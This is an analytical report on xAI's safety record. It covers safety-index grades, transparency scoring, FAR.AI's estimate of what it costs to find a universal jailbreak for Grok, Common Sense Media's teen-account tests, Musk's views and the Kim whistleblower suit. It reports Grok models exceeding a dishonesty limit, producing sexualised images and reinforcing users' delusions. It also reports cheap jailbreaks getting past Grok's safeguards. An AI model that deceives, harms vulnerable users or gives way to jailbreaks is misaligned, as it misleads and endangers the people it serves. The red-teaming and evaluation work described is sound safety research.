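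xAI received a D- in the first edition, when Meta got an F, according to United Nations University. It rose to a D in July 2025 and kept that grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). In July 2026 it failed.

| Domain | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D- | C+ |
| Current harms | F | F | B- |
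| Safety frameworks | D+ | D | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D | F | B |
| Information sharing | C | D | B+ |
| Overall | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | C+ (2.66) |

Anthropic came first in July 2026, ahead of OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh, the largest fall in rank of any company. That fall is a little misleading, because in December only 0.19 points separated xAI from Alibaba Cloud in last place. The fall in score is more informative. xAI lost 0.52 points, almost half its December score, although DeepSeek lost slightly more. xAI's F was close to a D-, which starts at 0.7.

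One reviewer cited "gaping holes" in xAI's dangerous capability evaluations, including a lack of any data on whether Grok could carry out AI research. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI assessed dangerous abilities in three areas (weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harmful manipulation), but not in AI research.

The panel also objected that xAI's framework names nobody with the authority to make safety decisions and sets up no advisory, audit or oversight body. It called the thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected a breach to a decision about release. This is somewhat harsh on the text, since the framework then in force presented its two numerical limits as conditions for deployment, but it fairly describes what xAI did, because the company had released two models that exceeded the limit on lying. The reviewers credited xAI with some useful work on how its models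 might cause harm.

For current harms, the graders cited Grok's sexualised images, including those of minors. xAI's grade in this domain did not change, because it already had an F, the lowest grade, in December 2025, before the worst of that incident.

xAI is far behind the leading companies, and the panel considered even those companies mediocre. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute found that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments while their models became more powerful.

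### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a French non-profit, assesses only how companies manage risk. Its founder, Siméon Campos, said the purpose of its ratings was to develop a clear standard for this. When SaferAI released its first ratings in 2024, Chow called xAI the "worst offender" in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. xAI had not yet published a safety framework.

In July 2025, SaferAI gave xAI a score of 18 percent, compared with 35 percent for Anthropic and 33 percent for OpenAI. A low score was almost inevitable because xAI still had only its February draft, which left the thresholds blank.

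Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), most of them at SaferAI, later set out a detailed method with 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries, and applied it to twelve companies' frameworks. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, decides what is acceptable and reduces them, and who is responsible for this work.

In its domain on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, though the institute's own panel decides the grades. If SaferAI missed something in xAI's framework, the institute's reviewers could easily have missed it too, so two low marks for the same document are weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

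### Fourteen points out of a hundred

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much companies disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each of 13 companies and gave a point for every yes. Two members of the team, which came from Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton, scored each answer separately. They agreed 89.4 percent of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion.

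xAI, which they scored for the first time, received 14 points and tied with the image company Midjourney for last place. The average was about 41, and IBM came first with 95. One of xAI's points was for disclosing that it trains Grok on its own computers. It earned five for information about the model and its release, and eight for information about how people may use Grok and how it should behave. It got nothing for describing its training data, its assessment of Grok's risks or the safeguards it had trained into the model.

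xAI did better on one topic. It earned three of the four points for explaining how its model is meant to behave, as many as Google and OpenAI. It had published its system prompts, described the character it wanted Grok to have and let users read the model's reasoning.

#### How xAI scored zero on risk thresholds

The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) gives the evidence and reasoning for each of the 100 scoring decisions. The indicator on risk thresholds shows how the scorers worked.

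1. They asked whether xAI disclosed its risk thresholds, meaning the levels of risk at which it would block, delay or change a release.
2. To earn the point, xAI had to make clear which harmful outcomes it scored, how it calculated the scores and what result would trigger action. It could also have earned the point by disclosing that it used no explicit thresholds.
3. The scorers found one relevant sentence, in the February 2025 draft of the RMF, where xAI wrote that it intended to choose the tests and set the thresholds in a future version.
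4. A plan to set thresholds does not disclose any, so they gave xAI zero.

That decision was correct for the draft but out of date when the index appeared in December, because the final RMF had contained two numerical limits since August.

The scorers were sometimes inconsistent. On one indicator, they gave no point for the draft's list of possible safeguards because the draft applied only to future models. On another, about protecting the company's products from attack, they gave a point for the same passage, although that objection applied there too. With consistent scoring, xAI would probably have received 13 points, which would have put it alone in last place.

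### What happened when outsiders tested Grok

The non-profit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* on July 29, 2026, three weeks after Grok 4.5's launch. The paper compared the safeguards of four models by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak" for each. It defined this as a reusable attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking.

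FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 the most vulnerable of the four models it tested. A universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that worked in every area, cost $58 to find for Grok, and an attack for hacking alone cost $24. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was also jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times the figure for Grok.

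xAI had reported that Grok 4.5 complied with only 0.73 percent of standard jailbreaks, but it used a fixed set of attacks. FAR.AI searched for ones that worked, as an attacker would, so its result is the better guide to what the safeguards would withstand.

xAI dropped its 5 percent limit on restricted queries shortly before Grok 4.5 came out. A universal jailbreak gets answers to more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in its area. If the limit had still applied, anyone could have asked xAI to explain the difference between the two figures. The result would not have proved a breach, because the two sets of questions differ and the limit may not have covered jailbreaks.

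FAR.AI acknowledged that it tested only a sample of possible attacks, so the two strongest models may still have vulnerabilities it did not find. It also acknowledged that its dollar figures assume the attacker uses FAR.AI's own tools and are not market prices. Even large errors in the estimates would not close a gap of this size.

#### Grok with teenage accounts

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews products for parents, began testing Grok in November 2025 and published its assessment on January 22, 2026. Its testers set up accounts for users aged 13 to 17 and tried the app, the website and @grok on X, with free and paid plans. They rated Grok against eight principles and found the risk "Unacceptable" on seven and "High" on the eighth, the use of data.

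They found many basic faults. Grok's website did not check ages, and the app only asked users their age, so a child could lie. Grok did not use clues from conversations to recognise teenagers. Even in Kids Mode, it gave biased answers, used sexually violent language and explained dangerous ideas in detail. In long conversations, a companion meant for teenagers could switch to the voices of the adult companions and to explicit content.

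The testers also reported that Grok missed signs of serious mental illness, discouraged users from seeking professional help and reinforced delusions. The companions sent notifications to draw users back and rewarded them for daily use. These findings support Boaz Barak's July 2025 complaint that the companions would worsen emotional dependence, although the testers looked at the design and did not follow real teenagers over time.

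On January 15, the day after X announced that @grok would stop undressing real people, the testers found it "still relatively easy" to get revealing deepfakes from a free account. This is early evidence that the block was incomplete, and it fits what Fontana and colleagues found on X in the following weeks.

The assessment shows that the failures happened but not how often. Its section on deepfakes also draws on news reports. But the testers avoided sophisticated jailbreaks that most teenagers could not use, so an ordinary child might run into the same failures.

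### How xAI has responded

xAI has cooperated with only one of these bodies, as far as the public record shows, and then it stopped. The Future of Life Institute emailed its latest survey to companies on April 20, 2026, and xAI did not return it, for the first time since the index began. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return theirs either. xAI does not appear to have explained its decision.

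Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to prepare reports on their transparency. Seven did, but xAI did not, so the team compiled xAI's report from public documents, as it did for five others, including Anthropic. It then sent all 13 companies their draft scores and gave them a week for a first response. Companies gained an average of 9.7 points at this stage, often by clarifying or correcting the record. It is not known whether xAI replied.

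xAI also appears not to have replied publicly to SaferAI, FAR.AI or Common Sense Media. It may have responded to them privately, since companies often deal with testers that way.

xAI later made some changes that its raters would have welcomed, but nothing connects them to the ratings. Its framework of June 30, 2026 made safety tests a precondition for release, which goes some way towards the panel's demand that test results should affect decisions. But it took effect before the panel's report came out. Grok 4.6 did better than Grok 4.5 on xAI's own jailbreak test, and appeared two weeks after FAR.AI's leaderboard. xAI could have been working on that improvement for months.

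### Paperwork, opinions and old evidence

The complaint that scorecards reward paperwork is largely true of the transparency index, which is meant to measure what companies publish. A company can earn points by disclosing that it lacks a safeguard, such as an oversight body that reviews its models before release. Stanford CRFM also gave xAI a point for rules that forbid users to sexualise children or depict people's likenesses in pornography. The index came out in December 2025, the month requests to undress people on X began to surge. xAI deserved the point because it had published the rules, but this did not help the people in the pictures.

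The AI Safety Index is less open to this objection. Its panel ranked Alibaba Cloud above xAI, even though xAI had a safety framework and several model cards while Alibaba Cloud had no framework. If documents alone decided the grades, xAI would have ranked higher. However, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that a company's score does not certify how safely any of its models performs.

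The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places in July 2026, and the four that did not took the bottom four. Answering can raise a company's score, because it is itself one of the indicators and because companies can use the survey to present evidence they have not published, for example on how they protect whistleblowers. Careful companies may also be more willing to answer questions. xAI was 0.05 points short of a D-, so completing the survey might well have spared it the F, but would not have brought it close to the leaders.

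Another objection is that the raters hold strong views about AI, as the Future of Life Institute does. Its president, Max Tegmark, blamed a lack of regulation for companies' poor results in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). One indicator in the institute's index is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company founded to build very advanced AI is unlikely to endorse this, however careful it is.

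These views matter most in the existential safety domain, where the reviewers judge whether companies have a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. But Anthropic got only a D+ there, and leaving the domain out would slightly widen its lead over xAI, because xAI is further behind on average in the other domains. A reader who dismisses talk of human extinction can still object to a chatbot that makes sexual images of children.

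The raters also don't all share the institute's outlook. Common Sense Media is concerned with children, and Wan and colleagues with openness. The index also uses safety benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, whose head, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, so there is little reason to suspect that those benchmarks are biased against the company.

The objection about old evidence is the most serious of the three, because AI companies release models faster than raters can grade them. Wan and colleagues graded each company's flagship model as of May 2025, which for xAI was Grok 3. By the time they published the scores in December, xAI had issued a card for Grok 4 and released two newer versions of its main model. Grading Grok 3 probably lowered xAI's score by a few points. Grok 4 would not have earned the point for publishing risk tests, though, because the index requires companies to release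 the results with the model and the Grok 4 card was six weeks late. Even with five extra points, xAI would have scored 19, well below the 26 needed for the middle group.

The AI Safety Index is only slightly more current. For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) stopped collecting evidence on November 8, nine days before xAI released Grok 4.1. For the next edition, it stopped on June 3, 2026, four weeks before xAI replaced its framework. The D for safety frameworks therefore applies to a document that was no longer in force when the grade appeared. It is hard to say whether the new framework would have scored higher or lower. It has a firmer rule on releases but no published limits, and the reviewers had already complained about a lack of measurable thresholds across the industry. The index also came too early for the reviewers to count the late model card for Grok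 4.5 against xAI.

Model tests go out of date even faster. FAR.AI's figure of $58 is for Grok 4.5, which xAI replaced as its flagship within two weeks, so anyone choosing a model today would need a new test.

### Whether the grades and the tests agree

The outside ratings agree about xAI. Of the four companies whose models FAR.AI tested, the institute's panel had also ranked xAI last, behind Google in third place and Anthropic and OpenAI above it. This agreement is weak evidence by itself, since chance alone would put xAI last one time in four. The size of the gap is more persuasive. Testers also used different methods to find two separate faults, weak protection against jailbreaks and poor treatment of teenagers, which adds to the evidence.

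The company grades also overlap with the tests, because the institute's domain on current harms includes benchmark results and real incidents involving Grok. xAI's marks for governance and safety frameworks, which were also low, are better for comparison because they concern what the company has set up and written down.

The grades are a much poorer guide for Google. The panel ranked it third of nine and praised parts of its framework, yet FAR.AI could jailbreak one of Google's models for under $300. A respectable company grade is therefore weak evidence that a particular model is safe. A bad grade may be more reliable evidence that a model is unsafe, though xAI is only one example. FAR.AI did not test models from DeepSeek or Mistral, the two companies the panel ranked below xAI, so its leaderboard cannot be used to compare Grok's safeguards with theirs.

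## Musk's warnings about AI and safety work inside xAI

Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone else who runs an AI company. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an MIT audience that developing it was like "summoning the demon". Musk has campaigned for stricter regulation ever since, as Nolan noted after xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report.

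In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had registered xAI in Nevada earlier that month, and he announced it in July. xAI's first models were much weaker than GPT-4, so training them did not break the letter's terms, but the company added a competitor to the race that the letter's signatories had criticised.

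In 2024 Musk estimated the chance that AI would end badly for humanity at about 10 to 20 percent, and in February 2025 he spoke of a 20 percent chance of annihilation.

Musk's support for California's SB 1047 is stronger evidence of his concern than his warnings are, because xAI was planning models large enough to fall under the bill. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans, accept outside audits and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In August 2024 Musk said that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. The governor vetoed it, and the TFAIA is its milder successor.

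At the Grok 4 launch in July 2025, Musk said that very advanced AI would most likely be good for humanity. He added that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Even if sincere, the remark was odd because Musk had the power to delay the launch.

### Musk under oath

Musk repeated his warnings in April 2026 while testifying in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission. On his first day he spoke of a "Terminator outcome" and said AI "could kill us all", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against ‘Terminator outcome’ in OpenAI testimony* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said of the jury, "They got it. It's enough" (SFist, 2026).

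The judge told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity during the trial. She pointed out to Musk's lawyers that, despite these risks, their client was building a company "in the exact same space", and added that the public did not want Musk in charge of humanity's future either (Fortune, 2026). The subject still came up in testimony, according to ABC News.

When OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk what he knew about the company's safety protocols, he replied that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought to make money, Axios reported. Under cross-examination, he then agreed that his own companies, including SpaceX, were all for-profit, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX had owned xAI since February, so Musk's objection to OpenAI also applies to xAI.

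xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider a public purpose as well as its shareholders' returns. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 9, 2024, less than two weeks before it signed the Seoul commitments and while Musk was suing OpenAI for drifting from its own mission. Benefit status is a weak constraint, and nothing shows that xAI tested its models less carefully without it. But it was the only part of xAI's legal structure that set it apart from an ordinary business.

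Musk also tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, as Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported. The attempt is weak evidence about his beliefs, since lawyers routinely try to exclude damaging material. The jury, which was not asked whether xAI was safe, rejected his claims in May.

### Truth-seeking as a safety method

Musk has argued since 2023 that the safest AI would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible, and at the Grok 4 launch he called truth-seeking the most important thing for AI safety. He reasons that an AI that wants to understand the universe would want to preserve humanity, because a planet with people is far more interesting than one without. The idea is attractive because nobody knows how to write down everything that people value, and an AI with its own reason to preserve humanity might be more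 reliable than one that follows a rule until it is strong enough to ignore it.

But an AI's interest in people would be poor protection for them. Biologists find mice interesting, and they still confine them and experiment on them. A curious AI could learn what it wanted from a small captive population, or from experiments nobody would agree to.

A deeper objection is that accurate beliefs do not produce good goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his "orthogonality thesis" that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If he is right, an AI could know exactly what people value and not care. A defender of Musk's theory could reply that a truth-seeking AI would discover moral truths too. That would help only if such truths exist and knowing them would move the AI to act on them, and philosophers disagree about both.

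Musk also argues that forcing an AI to say false things is dangerous in itself. He often uses the example of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills crew members after being ordered to complete a mission and hide the mission's purpose from them. A developer who rewards a model for saying what it does not believe is training it to deceive, and many safety researchers who reject the rest of Musk's theory would accept this point.

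The theory does not justify weak safeguards, however, because a model can refuse to answer without lying. It also offers almost no protection against malicious use, which takes up much of xAI's own framework, because the most dangerous answers are usually true. Accurate instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, would pass any test of honesty.

Someone must also decide which statements are false. Musk had Grok's view of the greatest threat to Western civilisation rewritten overnight, and an owner who can do that creates the same pressure that Musk warns about.

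xAI's record on lying is the best test of whether the company followed the theory. If forced falsehood is the main danger, the MASK dishonesty rate should have been the number that xAI guarded most carefully. Instead, it set a loose limit, released two models that exceeded it and later removed it.

Musk's last argument is that building AI gives him influence over how it develops. Other companies will build powerful AI whatever he does, so if worried people stay out, people who worry less will make the decisions. A developer with a leading model can study dangers that appear only in such models, show that precautions are practical and speak to governments with authority. Musk used similar reasoning when he helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a counterweight to Google.

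OpenAI is also a counterexample, since Musk himself says it became the kind of company it was meant to restrain. Every new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. The argument works only if the worried developer behaves better than the rest. xAI did so for a while by publishing more of Grok's prompts than most rivals did of theirs, but it lagged behind its rivals on safety reports.

### The people who worked on safety

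xAI's best-known safety figure, Dan Hendrycks, was an outside adviser. The most detailed account of the staff comes from Devin Kim, a former engineer who is suing the company, so it needs some caution. According to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers wrote, Kim joined in April 2024, when xAI had about thirty employees. He had worked at Amazon and at Scale AI, where he led a project on training data that taught OpenAI's systems to detect harmful content. He says he chose xAI partly because of Musk's warnings, and only after asking Hendrycks and a co-founder about its approach to risk.

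Kim worked mostly outside safety at xAI. He built a platform for collecting training data and another for inspecting how models behaved. In December 2024, after xAI released its image generator, he complained to Hendrycks and to Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who had become his supervisor, that safety had too few people and too little support. He moved to the safety team full-time only in July 2025, after Grok's antisemitic posts.

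Kim later told the New York City Council that three of the company's 200 technical employees, or 1.5 percent, worked on safety training while he was there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. The figure is one man's recollection, and "safety training" may leave out people who worked on security or tested models for dangerous abilities. xAI could correct it by publishing its own number.

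Several people who might have pressed for more safety work have left. Igor Babuschkin, who had answered for the February 2025 prompt change, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that supports AI safety research. In January 2026, as the scandal over sexualised images grew, CNN reported that three people who had worked on safety, including the head of product safety, had recently announced they were leaving. Kim alleges that most of the safety team left after his dismissal. In a team that small, "most" may mean very few people, but losing them would also be harder to make up for.

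Other former employees have spoken anonymously. One told The Verge in February 2026 that "safety is a dead org at xAI", and another said that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a kind of censorship. In January 2026, a source told CNN that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring". People who have just left a company may be bitter, and readers cannot judge the credibility of anonymous sources, but the accounts are consistent with one another and with xAI's marketing of Grok.

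The company still had a safety team in October 2026, according to its witness at the council hearing. The council's Speaker, Julie Menin, had just shown that Grok could make a sexualised image of her within seconds, and the witness said the team could look into it. X had announced nine months earlier that it had blocked such edits.

### What Devin Kim alleges

Kim sued xAI and SpaceX on June 9, 2026, in Santa Clara County Superior Court in California (case number 26CV495445). He says Ba fired him for raising safety concerns, but no court has found this to be true.

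According to Kim, Ba said in the autumn of 2024 that "AI will kill us all anyway" and that he wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible. In January 2025 Kim began warning that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed stronger tests of biological risk and more training for Grok to refuse dangerous questions. He says Ba responded to such concerns by saying that "AI safety is useless".

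Some of what Kim asked for appeared soon afterwards in xAI's August 2025 model card for Grok 4, which described tests of biological knowledge and filters for questions about biological weapons. Either xAI acted on his requests or the work was already under way. This suggests that Kim's picture of a company that ignored safety is a little too simple, though it does not show why Ba dismissed him.

Kim's other project, with Hendrycks, examined Grok's political bias and its treatment of different racial groups. He says he found that the model systematically discriminated because of how xAI had trained it, and that he sent a report to the legal department in August. On September 12 he briefed Musk, who allegedly complained that Ba could not name a single rubric xAI used to evaluate its models.

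Three days later, with a presentation to xAI's leaders planned for that week, Ba told Kim that the safety project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim called Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that there was no basis for the dismissal. Kim says Ba later gave Hendrycks changing reasons for the dismissal. That night Kim asked Musk for his job back and received no answer.

Other evidence bears on some of these claims:

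| Kim's allegation | Other public evidence |
|---|---|
| In August 2025 Ba misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests that EU law required, until Musk intervened | None on the alleged deception. xAI's card shows that Grok Code Fast 1, released that month, exceeded the company's limit on lying |
| The "MechaHitler" posts came from clumsy instructions meant to correct a bias | xAI also blamed instructions, but said that an update had restored old ones by accident |
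| Hendrycks opposed the dismissal | Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks has led. This fits the claim but makes Hendrycks a less independent witness |
| Most of the safety team later left | CNN reported three departures around the end of 2025 |

The allegation about the coding model is the most serious for xAI's written promises. If Kim is right, a co-founder was trying to get around European safety rules within about a month of xAI announcing that it would sign the safety chapter of the EU code. Kim does not explain which tests were involved or what Ba allegedly misrepresented.

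Kim says that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba disregarded these directives. Mullick (2026) notes in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* that the suit does not mainly blame Musk. Kim's account conflicts with the anonymous ones, in which Musk himself was the obstacle. Kim's direct contact with both men counts in his favour, but he has a legal interest in appearing as a loyal employee carrying out the chief executive's wishes. Elsewhere, his lawyers describe Musk's goal as a Grok that rejected anything Musk considered "woke".

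#### The law Kim relies on

Kim makes five claims. Two are for retaliation under sections 1102.5(b) and 98.6(a) of California's Labor Code. The others are wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy, unfair competition, and breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. In support of the last claim, he says xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting. He wants lost pay, damages for emotional distress and punitive damages.

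Under section 1102.5, Kim must show that he had reasonable cause to believe he was reporting a violation, even if Grok broke no law, and that his reports contributed to his dismissal. The company can then win only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. Section 98.6 also presumes retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected complaint, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. Kim says he was still reporting his findings three days before Ba dismissed him.

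Kim's difficulty may be in naming the laws he thought xAI was breaking. He cites a federal ban on sharing instructions for explosives and weapons of mass destruction with someone known to intend a violent crime, but a developer whose chatbot might help an unknown stranger does not obviously have that knowledge. He also cites a California statute under which nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI, which reads more like a principle than a rule for companies. His claim that xAI misled consumers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased is easier to connect to an enforceable law.

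xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report appears in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim had filed three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, when bad publicity would hurt most. That may have been tactical, but it has no bearing on whether his account is accurate. Neither company appears to have answered the allegations in detail since then, and the case does not appear to have produced a ruling by early December 2026.

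#### The hearing in New York

The New York City Council invited the large AI developers to a safety hearing on October 5, 2026. According to Stan's *'These firms owe it to the public'* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to testify under oath, while xAI received a subpoena. xAI missed that hearing but appeared at a second one on October 16, CBS News reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026).

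Kim repeated his main claims there. According to Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, Kim also said that the company had pressed him to bypass safety features, an accusation his lawsuit does not spell out. The company's witness, government affairs manager Gabriela Castillo Madrid, said under oath that she did not know about his dismissal. Menin told reporters afterwards that she believed this was a lie.

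No one has shown that it was, and a manager who deals with governments might not follow an employment case in California. But the suit had been public for four months, and the company had weeks to prepare a witness for a hearing on AI safety. The chair of the council's technology committee complained that the company could not answer basic questions, according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026). A better-informed witness could have disputed Kim's account. That month Menin also introduced a local bill that would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties recovered from AI companies that break the law, BKReader reported.

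### The promise not to retaliate

Ba fired Kim 26 days after xAI published its RMF, in which it said employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously and be protected from retaliation. If Kim's account is true, the dismissal violated the spirit of that promise.

Whether it broke the wording is less clear. Kim complained openly, to his managers, and much of what he reported concerned racial and political bias, which the RMF's limits did not cover. His warnings about biological weapons come closer, because the RMF dealt with those weapons directly, but he would still have had to report that xAI was failing to follow the RMF, not only that it should do more. His case is based on state law, not the RMF, so a verdict in his favour would not settle the question.

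xAI dropped the clause from its framework on June 30, 2026, three weeks after Kim sued. The company was rewriting the whole document, so the timing may be a coincidence. Its lawyers would nevertheless have had an obvious reason to dislike the sentence that month. New Mexico has since alleged that managers also dismissed staff warnings about sexual images, which suggests that the protection was worth keeping.

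### Why the warnings and the conduct differ

Musk probably believes his warnings about AI. He began making them in 2014, nine years before he had an AI company to promote, and he supported SB 1047, which would have cost xAI money. Kim, who has good reason to be angry with xAI, says that Musk expected proper testing. A wish to hurt competitors might still explain when and where Musk repeats the warnings. OpenAI argued that his lawsuit was meant to slow its growth and help xAI.

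Musk may instead be sincere but worried about different things. If he thinks the main danger is an AI trained to lie for political reasons, he would see many refusals and content filters as part of the problem. This accounts well for the permissive image tools and the complaints about "over-censoring", but not for xAI's poor results on honesty, where he and conventional safety researchers would want much the same thing.

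Competition explains more of the record. xAI started years after its main rivals and tried to catch up with a small staff. Kim alleges that Ba said he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed badly. A company in a hurry is likely to put few people on safety and publish reports after launch, and xAI did both. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are in the same race, and all three usually did better. Haste also does not explain failures that xAI could have avoided with an afternoon's work, such as giving no reason for missing the May 2025 deadline.

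Musk seems to believe in a distant catastrophe, but he probably has not seen ordinary precautions, such as testing, documentation and refusals, as the way to prevent it. xAI was also racing to catch up, so work he did not insist on probably received less priority.

Internal records could show whether this is right. If Musk saw the dishonesty scores for Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast before their release and approved both models anyway, it would be hard to argue that he cared most about truthful AI. If Ba kept the scores from him, Kim's version would be much more plausible. A launch delayed over a safety result, or a safety team that grew after Grok caught up with its rivals, would count against insincerity. If competition is the main cause, xAI will probably comply readily with rules that bind its rivals equally, such as the White House's demand for an outside auditor by December 31, 2026.

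If the case goes ahead, Kim's lawyers can ask for some of these records, including messages between Ba and Musk from September 2025. A settlement would probably keep them private.
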